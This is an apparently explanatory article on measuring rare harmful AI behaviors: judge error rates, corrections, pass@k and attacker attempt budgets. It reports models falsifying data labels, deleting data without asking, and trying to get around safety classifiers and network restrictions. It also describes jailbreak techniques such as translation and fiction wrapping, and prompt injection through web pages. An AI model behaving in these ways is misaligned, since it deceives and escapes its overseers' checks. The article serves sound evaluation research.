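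Both effects also depend on the judge making its errors independently. A judge that can't recognize a certain kind of harmful answer will miss it every time. False alarms can also cluster on particular prompts. If the judge always flagged refusals to one clean prompt in 500 and made no other false alarms, its average FPR would be 0.2%, but it would flag only that prompt, however many attempts the evaluator made.

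Published error rates are much higher than 0.2%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labeled answers to jailbreak attempts. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. At 3.9% per answer, a judge would wrongly flag at least one answer in 100 attempts for 98% of clean prompts.

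But a judge's FPR depends on the mix of answers it grades, and the set with the 3.9% rate contains no refusals. Refusals are the easiest clean answers to judge, and the most common ones when someone repeats a plainly worded harmful request. If 95% of the clean answers are refusals that the judge never flags, and it wrongly flags 3.9% of the rest, the overall FPR is about 0.2%.

### One set of requests, several judges

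In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge, keyword matching, counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second, a trained classifier, gave each answer a risk score. The third, Qwen3-30B, used a written rubric to assess whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

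The choice of judge could reverse the ranking of the attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong ranked first under keyword matching, with success on 96.0% of the 150 request-model pairs, and last under the rubric judge, with 2.7%. On Vicuna, one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. The classifier and the rubric judge also disagreed about DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction. Its success rate was zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric judge.

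The judges also disagreed about the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B described earlier, for which no judge had found a success with one answer per request. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success in 100 answers.

| Judge | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
| Rubric judge | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

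The share of requests that keyword matching flagged could rise from 0% to 100% even if it flagged few answers. If about 4% of the answers to each of 50 requests lacked a refusal phrase, one answer per request would give a 13% chance that every answer contained a refusal phrase, and 100 answers per request would give a 43% chance that every request had at least one answer without one. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

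The rubric judge and the manual review differ by only about four requests. If the manual review was right and the rubric judge scored every answer, a false positive rate of 0.15% would be enough to produce that difference.

Neither figure is a reliable reference, however. The manual review followed one author's subjective criteria, and nobody had checked the rubric judge against independent labels. The paper also doesn't fully specify which answers each judge received, so some of the disagreement could come from differences in the answers they judged. Nguyen and colleagues add that judges can disagree without either making an error if they define success differently.

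They also changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna. At first, DeepInception had one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Under the rubric judge, the rewriting attack had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception had 32%. When they gave DeepInception five answers and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

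More attempts probably explain much of DeepInception's gain, although judging five answers also creates five chances for a false positive. The drop for rewriting is harder to interpret because the change removed four of its starting points as well as most of its attempts. Rewriting also uses extra model calls to revise and check its prompts, so giving each method five answers doesn't equalize effort. With 50 requests and no repeats of the full experiment, the exact percentages are uncertain, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

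### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first formula for p:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes a judge better than random guessing, with a TPR above its FPR. In the example, (0.29% − 0.2%)/89.8% gives back 0.1%, so q_100 is 9.5%. The correction has to come before the at-least-once formula. Correcting the observed 25% with the same error rates would give about 28%, because the 0.2% chance of a false alarm on one attempt grows to 18% over 100 attempts, and the correction would still use 0.2%.

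For rare behaviors, the correction subtracts one small number from another, so a slight error in the FPR can change the result a lot. Assuming an FPR of 0.1% would give a corrected p of 0.21% and a q_100 of 19%, while assuming 0.3% would make the corrected p negative. Measuring an FPR of 0.2% to a standard error of 0.05 percentage points requires about 8,000 human-labeled clean answers.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates and is limited to values between 0 and 1. They also work out when correcting a judge is better than using the same number of human labels on a random sample of answers. By their formula, hand labeling is better in the example, because even with unlimited judge verdicts the corrected estimate has about 2.6 times the variance of the hand-labeled one. The correction would do better only if the FPR were below about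 0.07%.

A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge's TPR on biology questions exceeded its FPR by 38 percentage points for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 9 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used shared error rates to correct both models' scores, one comparison ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. The correction becomes unstable as the gap between TPR and FPR shrinks, and the corrected rate can then be less accurate than the raw rate.

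### Checking the flagged answers

Reading every flagged answer by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did, removes most false alarms but can't recover answers the judge missed. In the example, it would bring the observed q_100 down from 25% to 8.6%. The amount of reading grows with the number of attempts, and 10,000 attempts at one prompt produce about 20 false alarms. Sampling also has to continue after the reader rejects a flag, to avoid the artificial plateaus in Hughes and colleagues' data.

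*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a large check of this kind. People labeled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged, drawn from five attacks on four open models. On a balanced subset of those answers, four other judges did little better than chance. They may be much more accurate on ordinary answers, because one judge had already flagged every answer in this test. But a second judge in a real evaluation also gets answers selected this way.

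In one of that paper's comparisons, a best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The correction multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. This is reasonable when an attack stops at the first flag, but it lowers the rate too much when a prompt has several flagged answers, because any one of them could be real.

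*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for prompts with several flagged samples when it corrects for judge errors. Two people graded 400 flagged answers, and the judge's precision was only 54% for prompts with a single flag among k samples. But most of the successful prompts had more than one flag, and for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the correction lowered the success rate with 50 samples only from 65% to 62%. It lowered the one-sample rate from 32% to 25%, and would have lowered it to 19% with the 59% precision that the paper reports for single greedy answers.

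If an attack often succeeds, false alarms can therefore distort the results of repeated sampling less than those of a single attempt. This doesn't hold for rare behaviors. In the example with a 0.1% rate, 86% of the prompts flagged within 100 attempts were flagged only once.

A stricter second judge can remove many false alarms if its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real hits. If it accepts 5% of the false alarms, the observed q_100 falls to 8.7%, but if it accepts half of them, the figure is still 16.6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges share many errors. On answers that the other three judges all misjudged, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

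Asking the same judge again helps even less. Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The repeats changed nothing when the judge's temperature was 0, so they can only filter out random errors. Requiring ten out of ten also discards real hits. A judge with an independent 90% chance of recognizing a harmful answer each time would do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

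Validation should therefore use flagged answers from the same model and attack, chosen by the same selection rule. In the example, 1,000 random answers would contain about one real hit and two false alarms, far too few to measure either error rate. Flagged answers contain no misses, so estimating the TPR also requires people to find harmful answers among those the judge passed.

### Rates below the false-positive rate

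As p approaches zero, the observed rate levels off at the FPR. With an FPR of 0.2%, a prompt with a true rate of 0.01% has an observed rate of 0.209%, and a prompt that never shows the behavior has an observed rate of 0.2%. Their observed q_100 values are 18.9% and 18.1%, although the true values are 1% and zero. Separating the observed rates by two standard errors would take about a million judged answers, plus an equally precise estimate of the FPR for the prompt being tested. Without both, the evaluator can put an upper limit on p but can't show that it is above zero.

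Reading the flagged answers by hand works better here. Among 10,000 answers to the prompt with the 0.01% rate, the judge would flag on average about 20 clean answers and 0.9 real hits. One confirmed hit would prove that the behavior occurs. If none of the flagged answers were real hits, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.03% for p and 3.3% for q_100, assuming the judge catches 90% of real hits.

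*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, argues that a judge-reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without human labels. That is correct when the TPR is unknown. If human labels had established a TPR of 20%, 300 unflagged answers would put p below about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge. But if the judge can't recognize some form of the behavior at all, no number of unflagged answers limits how often that form occurs.

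## Choosing k and reporting the result

An evaluator can make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing k, since a behavior that rarely appears in ten attempts may be likely to appear at least once in a thousand. The right k depends on how many attempts someone will make and how much harm a single occurrence would do.

### One user and many users

For a person who asks a question once and reads the answer, the relevant figure is p, the at-least-once rate at k = 1. It describes that person's risk only if the test prompts resemble what people send. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives many safety scores as per-answer rates, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Readers can use such scores to rank two models, but not to estimate how often either will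 fail for a user.

Scores close to 100% also make large differences look small. In OpenAI's automated prompt-injection tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the new model, a gain of less than four percentage points, but the share that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attack were equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have fallen from 98% to 19%.

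A company that wants to know how often its model misbehaves unprompted needs the expected count. To estimate the underlying rate, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and sampled one new ending for each. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's endings (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, and 73 (0.135%) of the older GPT-5.6 Sol's. Over a million similar tasks, Astra's rate would mean about 630 flags, with a 95% interval of roughly 430 to 880. The at-least-once rate over a million tasks is practically 100% for both models, so it can't show that Astra is flagged about half as often as Sol.

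Sampling each task once is a good design here because it covers as many tasks as possible, but it can't show whether the 34 flags came from tasks that nearly always go wrong or from tasks that rarely do. The absolute rate is also less certain than the comparison. Another model simulated the tool responses, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

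Some published rates omit the number of completions they are based on. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. That is fewer than 100 per million, but without the total number of completions, a reader can't tell whether there were a few incidents or thousands.

### How many attempts an attacker gets

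Someone who wants a forbidden result can simply try again, so a single-attempt rate understates the risk from anyone persistent. VentureBeat reports an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By 200 attempts the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. (These two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so the safeguards may have saved only three scenarios.)

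Cost and rate limits set k directly. An attacker with $500 who pays 50 cents per attempt can make 1,000 attempts, and a limit of 50 requests a day allows 1,500 in a month. Detection takes a little more work. If each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker blocked, and nothing else stops them, the chance that they ever succeed is

p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.56% and d = 1%, as in the earlier example of coding attacks on Opus 5, this chance is 36%. An attacker who faced no detection would reach the same chance after about 80 attempts, so k = 80 describes the detectable attacker better than the 200 attempts in Anthropic's test. But OpenAI expects some attackers to spread their work over several accounts. With five accounts that the company can't link, the chance of at least one success rises to 89%.

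Some attackers don't need to retry. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. In this case, k is the number of agents that read the page, which may be thousands. The relevant p is the success rate of that particular text, because a text that never works will fail no matter how many agents read it.

A large k can also overstate the risk, even if the attacker is never detected, when one hit is of little use. In its threat model for biological weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defense, because it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Suppose a project needs answers to ten separate questions, and each attempt at a question has a 1% chance of success. With 100 attempts per question, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting any given answer but only a 1%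 chance of getting all ten. With 300 attempts per question, the chance of getting all ten is 60%. The need for repeated help therefore gives strong protection only if something else, such as banning accounts, limits the number of attempts.

The value of a hit also depends on whether the attacker can recognize it. An attacker who asks for a software exploit can run each candidate and keep the one that works, but one who asks for a laboratory procedure may have no easy way to tell one correct answer from 99 wrong ones. A large k is therefore easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biology.

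Since readers will disagree about detection and usefulness, a curve over many values of k is more helpful than a single point. For its multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI plots the model's success rate against the attacker's budget, which it calls n. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt, so its success rate at a budget of k is 1 − q_k.

### Whether a model can do something dangerous at all

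One verified success shows that a model can do something, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an existence proof, and their criticisms of success rates don't apply to it. The number of attempts matters when they all fail. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail five times in a row 77% of the time, and after five failures the 95% upper limit on p is still 45%.

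Evaluators often use pass@k for such tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, says in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that pass rates are the main statistics it reports.

The value of k can be small. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering with 262 compiled programs, OpenAI reports pass@1 and pass@4. At pass@4, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI counts the tokens from all four trials, so readers can see how many the extra attempts used.

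The security firm Irregular ran a test of long cyberattacks for the same system card. Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. Sol solved six and averaged 27%. Counting only the challenges each model solved at least once, this works out to a success rate of about 66% for Astra and 45% for Sol, so Astra was both more capable and more reliable. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of runs per challenge, so the at-least-once results are hard to compare with those from other tests.

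Other capability scores look like pass@k but measure something else. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pools partial progress from five attempts at each software vulnerability. The benchmark defines 16 steps toward a full exploit. If one attempt completes steps 1 to 8 and another completes steps 5 to 12, the model gets credit for 12 steps, even though neither completed more than eight. An attempt that achieves the final goal, running arbitrary code, earns full credit.

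In its test of online influence campaigns, Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each difficulty level, up from three in earlier releases, and reports the median score at the highest level. For a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training, the medians were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in the two scenarios. These medians describe a typical campaign, but the highest of the eight scores would better indicate what the model can do at its best.

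Testing several versions of a model adds attempts that k doesn't count. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested snapshots from different points in training and often reported whichever scored highest on a dangerous-capability test. This is cautious, but it raises scores partly through luck. If five snapshots each had a true success rate of 50% on 40 tasks, with one run per task, the highest score would average about 59%.

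### What evaluation software does with repeated runs

Much of this reporting depends on software defaults. UK AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, where repeated runs of a prompt are called "epochs". According to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, Inspect first combines the runs for each prompt and then combines the results across prompts. This order avoids the mistake of pooling attempts from different prompts. Inspect averages the runs by default, so it reports the mean per-sample rate unless the evaluator chooses another method.

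UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the alternatives. The table shows what some of them give for a prompt with one hit in five runs.

| Inspect setting | Result for one hit in five runs |
|---|---|
| mean | 20% |
| pass_at_2 | 40% |
| max | 100% |
| at_least_1 | 100% |
| at_least_2 | 0% |
| mode or majority | 0% |

The at_least_2 setting, which is easy to misread, requires at least two hits, whereas pass_at_2 estimates the chance of at least one hit in two attempts. The mode and majority settings are poor choices for rare behaviors because they ignore any behavior that appears in fewer than half the runs.

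When a user changes the number of runs from the command line, Inspect keeps the same rule for combining them. Going from 5 runs to 50 with the max setting therefore turns an estimate of q_5 into an estimate of q_50, but the result is still named "max". With pass_at_5, the extra runs only make the estimate of q_5 more precise.

Inspect's usual standard error treats each prompt as one observation, as clustering by prompt requires. If the user turns off the step that combines runs, the same function receives every run as a separate observation. The standard error will then usually be too small unless the user requests clustering.

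Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, the documentation for a tool that tests agents, says pass@k answers the question "can the agent do this at all?" With three successes in five trials and k = 5, the tool's unbiased subset estimator returns 100%, which the documentation describes as a guaranteed success. Success is guaranteed only for the five trials already run. For five new trials, the 95% interval for q_5 has a lower bound of about 55%.

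### Comparing figures at different k

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates at different k to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Such a comparison is usually meaningless, but it can be valid in one direction. If fewer patients survive two years on drug A than survive three years on drug B, then drug B is better at both times, because survival can only fall over time. Similar reasoning applies to q_k, which can only rise with k.

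Anthropic makes a valid comparison of this kind using a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, while at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time. Because the at-least-once rate can't fall as attempts are added, Opus 5 had the lower rate at every number of attempts from one to fifteen. The matched figures agree, with 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol at one attempt, and 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol at fifteen. The order could still reverse beyond fifteen attempts.

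The reverse pairing, a lower rate from fewer attempts, usually doesn't show which model is safer. Suppose model A has a rate of 2% with one attempt per scenario and model B has a rate of 20% with fifteen. Model A's rate at fifteen attempts could be anywhere from 2% to 26%, depending on how much its per-attempt rate varies across scenarios, so it may be no safer than model B despite the tenfold difference in reported rates.

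Only a very large gap makes the reverse pairing informative. For a smaller number of attempts a and a larger number b, provided the attempts don't learn from one another,

q_a ≤ q_b ≤ (b/a) × q_a

Opus 5's rate of 0.2% at one attempt therefore implies a rate of at most about 4% at fifteen, allowing for rounding. That is far below Sol's 20.0%, so even this pairing would have ranked the two models correctly.

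Rates with the same k are comparable only if the tests also match. OpenAI also used the Gray Swan benchmark with fifteen attempts and reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic reports 20.0% for the same model. OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the competition that supplied them. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are both values of q_15, but they don't show how the two models would compare on the same test.

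Estimated rates can be compared fairly when the number of samples n differs, but not when k differs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for Sol. Both results estimate a per-sample rate, so comparing 0.17% with 36% is fair. The larger n helps estimate Astra's lower rate precisely, since 100 runs at that rate would have had an 84% chance of showing no falsification. Comparing whether each model *ever* falsified labels would be unfair, because Astra was run a hundred times as often.

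### A worked report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and that readers can rarely correct a bad comparison without detailed logs. The following report of an invented evaluation contains enough detail to avoid these problems. In it, a hit is an answer that gives real help with a harmful request.

| Item | What the report gives | What a reader can work out |
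|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 requests, drawn at random from a list of 2,000, each in one plain wording | Which requests the averages represent, and whether another test is comparable |
| System | Exact model version, no standing instructions, no added safeguards | Whether the result applies to a particular product |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, no truncation, at most 2,000 tokens per answer | Whether a product with other settings needs a new test |
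| Samples (n) | 400 per prompt, 80,000 in total | The largest k that allows a direct estimate, which is 400 |
| Hits per prompt (c) | 0 on 150 prompts, 1 on 20, 2 on 10, 4 on 10, 20 on 6, 80 on 4 | q_k for any k up to 400, and how unequal the prompts are |
| Choice of k | 100, because the service blocked test accounts after about 100 refusals | Whether this k suits a different attacker |
| Mean per-sample rate | 0.65% (95% interval 0.25% to 1.05%) | The risk from one attempt, and the expected number of hits in many |
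| Mean q_100 | 13.1% (95% interval 9.4% to 16.8%) | The share of requests that 100 attempts would break |
| Judge errors | A model flagged 700 answers and people confirmed 520; people found no hits in 2,000 random unflagged answers | How many hits the judge may have missed |
| Independence | New conversation for every attempt, no caching, runs spread over three days, no clustering in the order of hits | Whether the attempts count as separate draws |
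| Stopping rule | n fixed in advance, with sampling continued after every hit | Whether ordinary estimates and intervals apply |

The hits per prompt are the most useful item for later comparisons. If another team tested its model at k = 10, a reader can apply the subset estimator to these counts and get a q_10 of 4.0% to compare with that team's result. From the mean rate of 0.65% alone, the reader could only place q_100, which was 13.1%, between 0.65% and 48%.

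The mean per-sample rate also depends more on a few prompts than q_100 does. The four worst prompts produced 320 of the 520 hits. Without them, the mean rate would fall from 0.65% to 0.26%, while q_100 would fall only from 13.1% to 11.3%. A different random draw of requests could therefore change the mean rate considerably, so its interval is rough.

The report gives a fairly precise average over 200 requests but much less information about any one of them. For a request with no hits in 400 samples, the 95% upper limit on q_100 is 53%, so the report can't establish that any one of the 150 requests with no hits is safe from a user who keeps retrying.

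The judge's misses matter more for q_100 than for the mean rate. Finding no hits in 2,000 unflagged answers puts the 95% upper limit on the hit rate among unflagged answers at 0.15%, or about 119 of the 79,300. Another 119 hits would raise the mean rate to only 0.80%. But if each came from a different prompt with no known hits, q_100 would more than double, to 28%. A team with time to read more answers should therefore start with unflagged ones from those 150 prompts.
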